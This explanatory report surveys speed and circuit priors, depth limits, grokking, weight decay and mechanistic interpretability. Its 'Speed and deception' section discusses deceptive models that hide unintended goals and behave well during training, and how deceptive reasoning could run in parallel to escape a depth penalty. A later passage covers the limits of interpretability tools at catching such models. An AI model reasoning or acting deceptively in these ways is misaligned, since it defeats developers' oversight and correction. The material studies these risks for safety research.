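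A *circuit-size prior* gives less weight to a logic circuit the more gates it has. Halving the weight for each gate isn't enough, because the number of possible circuits grows even faster, and the weights would add up to infinity. One workable version charges for the bits needed to write the circuit down. In a circuit with m two-input gates and n inputs, each gate needs 4 bits to name one of the 16 possible functions and log₂(m + n) bits for each of its two sources. A final bit marks whether another gate follows:

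P(circuit) ∝ 2^(−m · (2 log₂(m + n) + 5))

The seven XOR gates for eight-bit parity cost about 90 bits under this formula.

A *circuit-depth penalty* depends only on the longest path d:

P(circuit) ∝ 2^(−λd)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Extra gates are free as long as they don't lengthen that path.

"Speed" can refer to either size or depth. The t in the program priors counts every step of a serial machine, and such a machine takes as long to evaluate a tree of XOR gates as to run a loop. Program time is therefore closer to a circuit's size than to its depth.

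Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, proved a version of this. Their measure, KT, adds the number of steps, rather than its logarithm, to the program's length, and counts only the time needed to produce any one bit of x. If x lists a function's outputs for all inputs, KT and the size of the function's smallest circuit are each bounded by a polynomial in the other.

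Their other results show how little the older measures penalize computation. Kt is roughly the size of the smallest circuit that can also use gates for problems that take exponential time. Plain program length is roughly the size of the smallest circuit that can use gates for the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

### Scoring the parity solutions

The table below scores the four parity solutions. The gates and depths are those of the circuits, while the program lengths and step counts are invented. The stored table is a program that holds all 256 answers and looks up the right one, and its circuit counterpart is the OR of ANDs. Lower numbers are better:

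| Solution | Length in bits | Steps | Kt cost | Speed-prior cost | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop of XOR steps | 30 | 16 | 34 | 64 | 7 | 7 |
| Tree of XOR gates | 45 | 16 | 49 | 94 | 7 | 3 |
| Stored table | 286 | 2 | 287 | 573 | 129 | 2 |
| Threshold counting | 60 | 32 | 65 | 125 | 9 | 2 |

The Kt cost is |p| + log₂ t, and the speed-prior cost is 2|p| + log₂ t. The loop has the lowest cost under all three program priors and uses as many gates as the tree, but it has the greatest depth. The stored table is the longest program and uses the most gates, but it takes the fewest steps and ties for the lowest depth.

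The stored table still scores worse than the loop after adding a logarithmic penalty for running time. Its program is 256 bits longer, so it would have to run 2²⁵⁶ times faster to match the loop under Kt. On a task this small, both speed priors over programs still depend mostly on program length.

The ranking by depth depends on which gates are allowed. The table's circuit has a depth of 2 only because its gates can take any number of inputs. With two-input gates, each AND of eight bits takes three levels and the OR of 128 results takes seven, for a depth of 10. The XOR tree still has a depth of 3, so it is now the shallower circuit.

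### Unrolling a loop

A program can reuse an instruction as often as it likes, but an ordinary logic circuit uses each gate once per input. To turn a loop into a circuit, one has to *unroll* it by writing out a separate copy of its body for every round. If the parity loop takes two steps per bit, its costs grow as follows:

| Measure | 8 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | 30 | 30 |
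| Kt, length plus log of steps | 34 | 38 |
| KT, length plus steps | 46 | 230 |
| Description of the unrolled circuit | 90 | 2,007 |
| Depth of the unrolled circuit | 7 | 99 |

A short program can therefore become an enormous circuit, but a circuit with few gates always has a short description. Allender and colleagues give a general bound on the length of that description, a constant times m(log m + log n) bits for a circuit with m connections and n inputs.

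Looped transformers raise the same accounting problem. Geiping and colleagues' model counts as eight layers by description length and 132 by circuit size or depth. An ordinary transformer is like the unrolled circuit because its layers don't share weights, which is why the network that Wang and colleagues trained on two-hop questions needed a second copy of its facts.

These copies add nothing to a pure depth penalty, which also permits lookup tables. A circuit of two-input gates can store any assignment of answers to the 256 eight-bit strings at a depth of about 10, even if the answers are random. A depth penalty therefore can't favour a rule over a memorised list of the same depth.

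### Whether fast solutions generalise

*Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) uses "speed prior" for a family of priors that includes any mix of circuit size and depth, or of program length and running time, with time measured as the maximum or average over inputs. Hubinger argues that such priors often generalise badly, even on simple problems, because they favour memorising and *loop inlining*. An inlined loop contains only as many rounds as the training examples needed, so it fails on inputs that need more.

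His example is a simulation of balls bouncing in a box. During training, most balls collide only with their neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair of balls, because a rule that singles out neighbours takes extra code. The fastest program checks only neighbours, which for 100 balls with six neighbours each means 300 checks instead of 4,950. It works throughout training but fails when the balls mix.

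Hubinger replies that the damage depends on the data and the exact prior. A circuit-size prior should still handle collisions at new places within a region, and training data with enough mixing would teach the full rule. He adds that a pure length prior isn't a fair comparison, because nobody can implement one competitively.

Filan and colleagues' theorems also limit the objection. If some program computes a sequence in polynomial time, a predictor based on either of their two speed priors makes at most on the order of log n errors in the first n symbols. Storing n bits directly takes about n bits of program, while the penalty for computing them by a rule is a fixed length plus the logarithm of the running time, so the priors favour the rule once the sequence is long enough. These priors generalise because they penalise length as well as time, so the objection applies mainly to priors that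 penalise little except time or depth.

Hubinger makes the stronger claim that a large enough penalty on time or depth always leads to a lookup table. A commenter on his post disputes this for depth. A table with N entries needs a depth of about log N, while a function that just returns the last bit of its input needs almost none. A depth penalty favors a table only when no shallower circuit exists, so it would favor the simple circuit here, as it favors the XOR tree over the table when all gates have two inputs.

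Most speed priors also require a choice of how much weight to give length relative to time. Running time alone can't define a prior over Turing machines, because infinitely many of them stop within any given number of steps. Hubinger argues that circuit size avoids this problem, because the number of gates is itself a kind of description length. The 90-bit description of the XOR circuit illustrates this. But this implicit simplicity prior gives regular and irregular circuits of the same size equal weight, whereas a length prior favours the regular ones. Hubinger also sees no particular reason why the balance circuit size strikes between length and time would be the right one for safety.

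The Standard Model of particle physics fits on a page but is very hard to simulate, which counts in favour of a length prior for predicting the physical world. The human brain, by contrast, has a huge memory and slow serial steps, and natural selection favoured brains that saved energy. Hubinger suggests that speed priors may therefore do well at modelling brains and other things that evolved to be efficient.

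### Double descent

Hubinger's most empirical argument against speed priors concerns *double descent*. As networks trained on the same data get larger, their performance on new data first improves, then worsens, then improves again. It is worst at about the size where the network can just fit its training data perfectly. If a smaller network counts as a faster one, then choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing the size that does worst on new data.

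The commenters reply that these experiments vary the networks' *width*. Networks of equal depth take about the same serial time regardless of width, so the experiments provide little evidence about a penalty on depth. Hubinger accepts a similar point in his post and adds that, according to scaling research, networks with very different width-to-depth ratios can perform equally well.

The argument still has some force against a penalty on total size, because wider networks perform more operations. But the experiments measure the size of the trained network, which can be much larger than the smallest circuit that computes the same function. For example, the 100-neuron network for |x| could be cut to two neurons without changing any output. Double descent shows that gradient descent generalizes poorly when the network has barely enough parameters to fit the data. A method that searched all circuits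 and returned the smallest one that fits the data might generalize better.

### Speed and deception

These priors entered the AI safety debate because of a worry about *deceptive* models, which have a goal their developers didn't intend and behave well in training because they have worked out that doing so serves this goal. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a daemon, meaning a reasoner with its own goals. If the daemon does complex reasoning to decide whether to predict well, one could replace that reasoning with a hard-wired "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and would always choose to predict well, so the smallest circuit should have no daemon.

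A prior that favors short programs may have the opposite effect. According to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of a talk by Hubinger, deceptive models are simpler than aligned ones but slower. A deceptive model can have any easily described goal and work out what its developers want as a means to that goal, while an aligned model has to store what they want.

The argument from speed works better for size than for depth. Suppose a task takes 5,000 gates with a longest path of 60, and deceptive reasoning takes another 1,000 gates with a longest path of 40. The deceptive reasoning makes the circuit 20 per cent larger. But if the circuit computes *whether* to behave in parallel with the task, one more gate can combine the two results, and the depth rises only from 60 to 61. The depth would rise to about 100 if the circuit had to compute *what* its developers want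 before starting the task.

Hubinger raises three objections to the argument:

- **The trade-off with length is unknown.** A usable speed prior also has to charge for length, and the aligned model's saving in time may not make up for its longer description.
- **Models can cache conclusions.** A model with memory can work out once that it should behave well, store the result and look it up afterwards. If 1,000 steps of reasoning serve a million inputs, the average cost is a thousandth of a step per input.
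- **Fast searches don't find the fastest algorithms.** A model trained on varied tasks may itself search for an algorithm to solve each one, and the prior on the model doesn't carry over to what this inner search finds.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) develops the last objection. Suppose testing a candidate algorithm takes 100 steps, and the inner search has already found one that solves the task in 50. Testing another candidate would take more steps than it could save, so a fast search stops. It tends to return whichever algorithm is easiest to find, which is likely to have a short description and so, by the argument from length, may be deceptive. Hubinger counters that length priors have a similar problem, because the simplest search procedure needn't measure simplicity the same way as the prior that selected it.

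A related hope appears in a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. A *direct translator* answers from the model's own knowledge, while a *human imitator* gives the answer a person would believe. Imitation seems to take more computation, because it has to simulate a person's reasoning for every question, whereas the translator can reuse what the model has already computed. Hubinger doubts that this difference is enough to favor the translator, which could be far more complicated to describe. A prior that penalizes length enough to rule out lookup tables might therefore still favor the imitator.

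None of these arguments is based on experiments with deceptive models, and Hubinger is sceptical that a speed prior could solve the problem alone. He thinks favouring speed would probably make models safer but might also make them less capable. The summary of his talk is more pessimistic and predicts that models trained to use less computation will be uncompetitive. A depth penalty might reduce capability the least, if networks of very different shapes perform equally well. But deceptive reasoning could also avoid this penalty most easily, by running in parallel with the task.

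## Does limited depth push networks toward wide, redundant circuits?

Language models have a fixed number of layers, and researchers keep finding many overlapping mechanisms inside them. It is tempting to conclude that the limited depth causes the overlap. That argument needs four premises:

1. A forward pass allows only so many steps in sequence, and steps within that limit cost nothing extra.
2. Some tasks have a short serial solution that takes too many steps and a wider, shallower one that fits.
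3. Training rewards every partial rule that lowers the loss, so a network picks up many rules before it has any complete procedure.
4. Nothing removes a mechanism that duplicates another, as long as it works.

If all four premises hold, a network should end up with many shallow, overlapping rules even for tasks that a short program could do. But for small tasks such as three-digit addition, this conclusion depends more on the premise about training than on the two about depth.

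### Where the limit on steps matters

The architecture limits a model's depth, but the model runs all its layers however many a procedure uses. A 20-step procedure that fits therefore takes no longer than a 3-step one. This weakens the argument that limited depth pushes networks toward wide, shallow circuits, because the limit matters only when the serial solution needs more layers than the model has.

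Such tasks exist, and Liu and colleagues describe a direct trade of depth for width. A network can process an automaton's input in chunks, with each layer carrying out several state changes at once. Unless the network exploits the automaton's structure, each layer has to handle every possible chunk separately. For 100 symbols that are each 0 or 1, the numbers are:

| Symbols per layer | Layers | Possible chunks |
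|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 5 | 1,048,576 |

Merging neighbouring steps in pairs, as in the cup game, avoids this explosion. Limited depth therefore forces a network to be very wide only if no compact parallel solution exists, or if training doesn't find one.

Adding three-digit numbers takes far fewer serial steps than Llama 3 8B's depth allows. The school method takes about three steps, one per column, and the model has about 16 layers left once both numbers have reached the last position. Yet researchers haven't found evidence that the model uses this method.

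Sharing these layers with thousands of other tasks would leave arithmetic with fewer neurons but the same number of steps, so sharing can't explain why the model doesn't work through the columns in order.

### What gradient descent can reach

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each chosen to reduce the loss. A network that guesses evenly among the 301 numbers from 0 to 300 has a loss of 5.7. A rule that narrows the answer to the 31 numbers from 150 to 180 cuts the loss to 3.4. Adding a last-digit rule leaves three candidates and a loss of 1.1. Either rule would also reduce the loss if learned first, so training can add such rules one at a time.

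Parity is the opposite case. Knowing whether the first 99 of 100 random bits contain an odd number of ones doesn't help predict whether all 100 do, because the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A partly learned procedure therefore doesn't reduce the loss. This fits the finding that transformers learned parity when they received the correct running answer at every position but not when they received only the final answer.

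Column addition lies between the two. A network that adds each column and ignores the carries still gets the last digit right, so training would reward part of a serial procedure too. The premise explains why partial rules come early, but it doesn't imply that they must be about ranges and remainders.

Training can also require a different depth from the one that is enough in theory. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) trained transformers on automata that compute numbers, using sequences of 64 steps. In theory, about six layers should be enough. For more than half of the automata, training reached the target error at some depth, but that depth didn't always match the theory. For some automata, no tested depth was enough.

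### When a compact circuit replaces a memorised one

Networks may learn partial solutions first and later lose them. Nanda and colleagues tracked the memorised solution and the rotation algorithm separately throughout the training of a one-layer network that learned addition modulo 113. They measured the loss with the algorithm's five frequencies removed from the output, and again with only those frequencies kept.

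| Phase | Passes through the training data | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network fits the training examples without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation algorithm grows, but accuracy on new examples stays low |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution disappears, and accuracy on new examples jumps |

Training thus built a general method alongside a solution that already worked, then removed the older solution. The main cause seems to be *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Without it or some other form of regularisation, these networks didn't generalise.

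Varma, Shah and colleagues turned this into a theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. In their theory, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. A memorising circuit must store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a general circuit's efficiency stays the same. At some critical training set size, the two are equally efficient.

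The theory predicted that a network that has already generalised should return to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of the data. Varma and colleagues confirmed this "ungrokking". Test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero around a threshold size for the training data. As the theory also predicted, the strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. Near the threshold size, they looked for networks that would settle on a mixture of the memorising and generalising circuits, and at least 6 of 200 training runs did.

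These results are strong evidence that a network can replace its first working solution with another during training. They are weaker evidence about serial algorithms, because the rotation algorithm is parallel. The network that learned to chain invented facts is a better example, because a two-step mechanism replaced its memorised combinations.

It is also unclear how far the theory extends to language models. Varma and colleagues point out that their account requires an inefficient memorising group of circuits and an efficient general group, with nothing in between. Real tasks probably have many circuits of intermediate efficiency, and a rule such as "the result ends in 8" looks like one of them. In Pythia-6.9B, the arithmetic heuristics kept building up until training ended, with no sign that anything was replacing them.

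### Whether weight decay removes duplicates

Weight decay acts on duplicates too, so it isn't true that nothing does. But it can favour them as well as remove them. Varma and colleagues analysed several circuits that give the same outputs on the training data. If circuit i has strength wᵢ, its contribution to the weight penalty is proportional to:

(wᵢ^(1/κ) · Pᵢ)²

Pᵢ is the size of the circuit's weights at strength 1, so a lower value means a more efficient circuit. The exponent κ describes how output grows with the weights. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ.

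Suppose the network needs a total strength of 4 and can use either one circuit or two equally efficient ones:

| κ | One circuit with strength 4 | Two circuits with strength 2 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

If κ is below 2, dividing the work among circuits reduces the weight-decay penalty, so even less efficient duplicates keep some strength. With κ at 1.2, a circuit whose weights are twice as large keeps an eighth of the strength of the more efficient one. If κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuits remain. Weight decay could therefore preserve copies of a mechanism that passes through one layer of weights and remove copies of a deeper one.

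The theorem treats circuits as separate, each with its own strength, but parts of a transformer share inputs and outputs. It also applies only to exact duplicates. Overlapping arithmetic rules and layers that average out each other's errors differ enough that removing one raises the loss. Much of what looks redundant in a language model may survive because it improves predictions, not because training fails to remove it.

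### Separating three causes

Limited depth competes with two other explanations for wide mechanisms. Gradient descent may be unable to reach a serial solution that would fit, or the data and the way the tokenizer splits it may make rules good enough. Each suggests a different change to training:

| Suspected cause | Change | Expected result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Limited depth | Add layers but keep the number of weights the same | Serial steps replace rules once they fit |
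| Reach of gradient descent | Give feedback on intermediate results, then stop | A serial procedure appears at the same depth and lasts |
| Data and tokenisation | Use more varied problems, or split numbers into digits | A general method replaces rules at the same depth |

A good experiment would train small models on the same task under all eight combinations of these changes. Researchers would then swap intermediate results inside each model, since accuracy alone can't show which mechanism it learned.

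Another especially informative test would be to build a column-by-column procedure into a network's weights, then continue training on final answers only. If the procedure survives, the difficulty lies in finding it, but if rules replace it, the training objective itself must favour them. In the ungrokking experiments, researchers similarly started from a general solution and checked whether it lasted.

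Researchers have run parts of this experiment. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a 36-layer model with a wider 9-layer one, each with 1.01 billion parameters outside the embeddings. The deeper model was consistently better, but the report doesn't establish the depth at which the benefit stops. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) argues instead that transformers should be wider, and that even a stable deep model may be suboptimal beyond a critical depth. Even if either paper is right about performance, that wouldn't show whether the extra layers replace rules with serial steps.

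The evidence that training matters is more direct. Kapl and colleagues' grown models used their late layers more than an ordinary model with the same depth and training text, so the number of layers alone doesn't determine how much depth a model uses.

Data can also change the mechanism. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The number of chains helped determine whether a network memorised them or generalised to new ones, and the network used distinct subcircuits for the two. For addition, the tokenizer also affects whether a model learns circular representations.

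For arithmetic, the evidence that gradient descent and the data cause wide, redundant circuits is stronger than the evidence that limited depth does. Limited depth is a stronger explanation for long chains of dependent steps, where models with more layers can handle more steps before their accuracy collapses.

### Why running time can't rank the solutions

These causes should also be reflected in the prior that best describes training. A penalty on running time is a poor candidate for that prior. An ordinary transformer does the same multiplications whatever its weights are, even where a weight is zero. A lookup table, a bag of heuristics and a serial algorithm in the same architecture all take the same time to run, so the penalty leaves their relative prior probabilities unchanged.

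Some critics go further and reject program and circuit priors altogether. They argue that deep learning adjusts the parameters of one arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching over programs or circuits of different lengths, so results about Solomonoff's prior or speed priors don't apply to it.

Defenders reply that one can restrict these priors to algorithms of a fixed size. Training can also favour small circuits inside a network of fixed size, like the two neurons that compute the entire output of the 100-neuron network for |x|.

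Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, makes this link precise for residual networks, whose layers add to a shared stream as a transformer's do, but which have no attention. A simplified version of his complexity measure is:

R = sum over all weights of |weight| × (how strongly the output responds to that weight)

If R is small, one can delete most connections at random, strengthen the rest to compensate, and barely change the output. Up to a constant factor, R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error below ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 connections, however large the original network was.

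This simple form is only a heuristic argument, but Jacot proves a similar result with a more complicated measure, along with a partial converse showing that small circuits can be turned into networks with low complexity. Together these results imply that minimising the measure finds a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible. If a task needs 1,000 gates, the circuit found could have about a million. The theory concerns hard functions, for which halving the error takes more than four times as many gates.

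One side of the proof uses a size measure that favours circuits with few, wide layers. By that measure, 64 gates count as 64 if they are all in one layer but as 512 if they are in a chain. Jacot thinks this preference for width, which resembles the one the original argument predicts, is probably an artefact of the proof. He also hasn't shown that ordinary training minimises his measure.

In a different reply, *Proof idea SLT to AIT* proposes that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks is equivalent to a form of Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory, though its author calls this an early-stage sketch. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, bounds such a learner's prediction error, including on inputs unlike its training data. An objection in *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* is that gradient descent searches locally, which typically makes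 it a completely different learner from one that weighs all settings of the weights by Bayes' rule.

### A bias toward simple functions

Experiments on small networks suggest that the two learners are closer than this objection implies. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied functions that turn seven bits into one. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ such functions. The researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. This gives a prior over functions:

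P(f) = the probability that random weights make the network compute f

They estimated a function's complexity K by compressing the list of its 128 outputs. With suitable initial weights, P(f) was roughly proportional to 2^(−K), much like Solomonoff's prior. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so each level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the bias were slightly weaker, say 2^(−0.9K), functions 100 bits more complex would together be about 1,000 times as likely as the simpler ones.

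Mingard and colleagues tested this by starting some networks with much larger random weights, which weakens the bias. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no training errors. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse on the other 64 inputs when the target function was simple. Bayes' rule with the measured prior also predicted fairly well how complex the functions found by gradient descent would be.

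Depth can strengthen or weaken this bias. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that adding ReLU layers to extremely wide networks increases the bias toward functions that give nearly the same output for every input. But in Mingard and colleagues' image classifiers, which used a different activation function, adding layers made networks with large initial weights generalise worse.

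None of this explains how a network computes the function it learns. The four parity circuits compute the same function, so a prior over functions gives them a single shared probability. Choosing among them requires a *prior over mechanisms*. A network could have a strong bias toward simple functions and still compute them in a complicated way.

*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) connects the two kinds of prior in simplified networks with discrete weights. Each network corresponds to a logical formula made of ANDs joined by OR. The prior exponentially favours functions with short formulas, and the shortest formula corresponds to the smallest weights that compute the function. Weight decay therefore penalises formula length.

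In this toy model, training favours *fewer* parallel rules, which goes against the idea that shallow networks accumulate redundant ones. But the bias is toward functions that are simple when written as a two-level formula, which is a wide, shallow kind of circuit. Some functions with short serial programs, such as parity, look very complex by that measure.

### A bias toward shallow solutions

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) looked at mechanisms more directly in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a network's *effective depth* as the first layer at which a simple classifier can correctly classify nearly all the training images. The classifier averages the activations for each class, then assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

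On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks with eight or more hidden layers could all classify the images by about the same layer, however many layers followed. The researchers put the networks' effective depth at seven. Limited depth can't be what keeps the solution shallow if adding layers doesn't make it deeper.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, assigning random labels to 2 per cent of the images raised the networks' effective depth from 5 to 10. Memorising exceptions therefore took more layers, which doesn't fit the view that memorisation works like a wide, shallow lookup table.

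Two networks can compute the same function at different effective depths, and Galanti and colleagues caution that training doesn't necessarily find the lowest possible depth. The measure shows only the layer at which the class becomes easy to read, and later layers may still improve the answer. Language models may behave differently from these image classifiers, since the larger of two Qwen models seemed to spread similar computation over more layers.

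Weight size is the most promising basis for a prior over mechanisms because it can distinguish solutions that compute the same function in equal time. Researchers could test it on arithmetic by building an exact addition procedure into a model like Llama 3 8B and comparing the size of its weights with that of the learned rules' weights when both produce the same logits. If the exact procedure needs smaller weights and ordinary training still doesn't find it, the obstacle is the path gradient descent takes rather than the prior.

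## What wide heuristic computation means for understanding models from the inside

Llama 3 8B uses thousands of neurons for simple arithmetic. If the rest of its behaviour works the same way, a complete explanation of the model would be an enormous list of rules. That is a problem for *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that tries to explain neural networks' behaviour by studying their internal parts. But some people in the field see it as good news, because each small rule is easy to understand.

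### The case against a short explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the pessimistic case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They respond in part to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, into a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

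They also argue that any summary leaves out unusual cases, which carry many of the risks. If a rule affects one prompt in a million, a researcher who examines 100,000 prompts has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing its effect. But in a service that answers a billion prompts a day, the rule would act about 1,000 times daily.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules.

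The argument from size is weaker than it looks. Many of the weights probably store facts, and we can understand how a model looks up a fact without listing every fact it stores. A short rule can also generate a long list, such as Othello's 1,036 move patterns. The argument from rare inputs is harder to answer, because any summary leaves something out.

### A rough count of the rules

Each of the four arithmetic operators needs about 3,200 neurons in Llama 3 8B, and about 45 per cent of those serve only that operator. Across the four operators, that makes 5,760 single-operator neurons. The shared neurons add another 3,520 if each serves two operators, or 1,760 if each serves all four. So arithmetic on small numbers uses between 7,500 and 9,300 neurons, about 2 per cent of the model's total.

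If every task had 1,440 neurons to itself, the model would run out after about 310 tasks. So most tasks must need fewer neurons or share more of them, or the same neuron must implement different rules on different inputs.

A general estimate needs four numbers:

distinct rules = tasks × rules per task × (p + (1 − p) / k)

Here p is the share of a task's rules that no other task uses, and k is the number of tasks that use each shared rule. In the table, the figure of 200 rules per task comes from Arora and colleagues' circuits for subject-verb agreement, and the figure of 3,200 comes from arithmetic, where p was 45 per cent. The other inputs are guesses.

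| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Rules per task | 200 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| Rules that serve one task (p) | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| Tasks per shared rule (k) | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Distinct rules | 24,000 | 2.1 million | 146 million |
| Time to read the list | 31 hours | 1.4 working years | 97 working years |
| Length compared with the weights | 0.02% | 2% | 110% |

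The last two rows assume 20 words per rule and a model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each. An account could be as long as the model, but only near the top of a range that spans almost four orders of magnitude. The middle column is unreliable because even what counts as a "task" is arbitrary.

The list also leaves out how the rules interact. The middle estimate implies about 2 trillion pairs of rules, and the weights don't clearly show which pairs matter. According to a 2026 post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, large weights can connect two components that never interact on real text.

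### The case that small rules are easier to read

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 LessWrong essay, takes the optimistic side. It speculates that a network consists of simple local functions learned from the training data, with later layers using the outputs of earlier ones. A single layer can't compute anything very complicated, so each function should have a short description.

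The author guesses that between 1,000 and a million heuristics contribute to one forward pass, and suggests using language models to sort through them. The least ambitious goal is to explain single passes, even if that reveals nothing about other inputs. A harder goal is to find all the heuristics for one kind of task. The most ambitious is to know every heuristic and how they combine, and only this goal requires a complete list.

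One reader objected that logic gates are easy to understand, but a computer built from them isn't. The author replied that people probably don't need to understand so many rules at once. This reply works well for rules that act in parallel, because a researcher can study one contribution to an answer while ignoring the others. It works less well when later rules depend on earlier ones.

The essay also concedes that one can break any computation into heuristics if one uses enough of them. The testable claim is that people can understand the individual heuristics. The evidence for that claim is skewed, because simple rules are the easiest for researchers to find.

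### Short chains can do difficult work

A limit on the number of dependent steps is a poor guide to how difficult a model's hidden reasoning can be, because each step can combine thousands of cues. Optimists can also point out that a fixed number of layers leaves little room for a long hidden chain of reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra already solves hard maths problems without written steps.

Some evidence suggests that people can read these steps. The *Jacobian lens* estimates how a small change in a middle layer's activations would affect a particular word's score later on. Averaging over many prompts gives one direction for each word. *The Story So Far* (2026), an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. The direction for "France" became active, although the word appeared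 in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this direction with the one for "China", Claude answered with the yuan. Disrupting these directions left Claude able to do easy tasks but not hard ones.

So on at least some questions, the model passes through intermediate results that people can name. But these directions account for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in a typical concept's representation, and a step that no single word describes might not show up. When critics said in September 2026 that GPT-6's design weakened its chain of thought, interpretability experts replied that their tools weren't yet good enough to replace the chain of thought.

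Some tools may also make a model look shallower than it is. One is the *cross-layer transcoder*, a type of stand-in for the model that Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its features read from one layer and can write to all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested these transcoders on a toy Boolean model whose mechanism was known, and showed that they could rewrite a multi-step chain as a sum of one-step rules that matched the model's behaviour. For example, if a network computes B from A and then C from B, a feature that detects A can write C directly.

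This bias makes intermediate steps harder to find, so the step through Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably real, but the direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin could be partly an artefact.

### Full or partial understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team writes that this goal still seems far out of reach and that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding. It now measures progress with *proxy tasks*, tests on current models that stand in for a safety problem expected later.

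The team had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that translate a model's activations into a long list of mostly inactive features. It had predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still thinks sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for. It wants more researchers to choose pragmatic work, though it doesn't want ambitious work to stop.

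The podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, the team's leader, in July 2025, and described a realistic aim in his summary as detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time. A tool that achieved this would probably detect a covered concept that the model used repeatedly, but it would always miss the 10 per cent of concepts it didn't cover. The forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as seeing no "realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give robust guarantees.

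Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model, and that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests. A commenter replied that models absorb much of the world's detail and no person can keep all of it in mind.

An AI system could store the full account and answer questions about it, which would make the reading times in the table irrelevant, but people would then have to trust that system. Barez and colleagues warn that an automated explainer can repeat the same mistake across every feature it labels, and they rate automated methods low on robustness to deception.

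### Training models with fewer connections

Another response is to train networks whose mechanisms are simpler from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons. This is much like a circuit-size prior, because it limits the number of connections without limiting depth.

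The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they held the rest of the model at its average activity. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted the training text equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it implements a short serial algorithm. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

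The circuit for closing nested lists is a heuristic that averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a long text dilutes the signal. The team predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A mechanism simple enough to read can therefore still fail on unusual inputs, but here the researchers could work out in advance which inputs those were.

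Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve on both counts, but the team has struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It doesn't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

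The analysis is slow too. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. At that rate, one person would need about 40 working years to cover 10,000 tasks.

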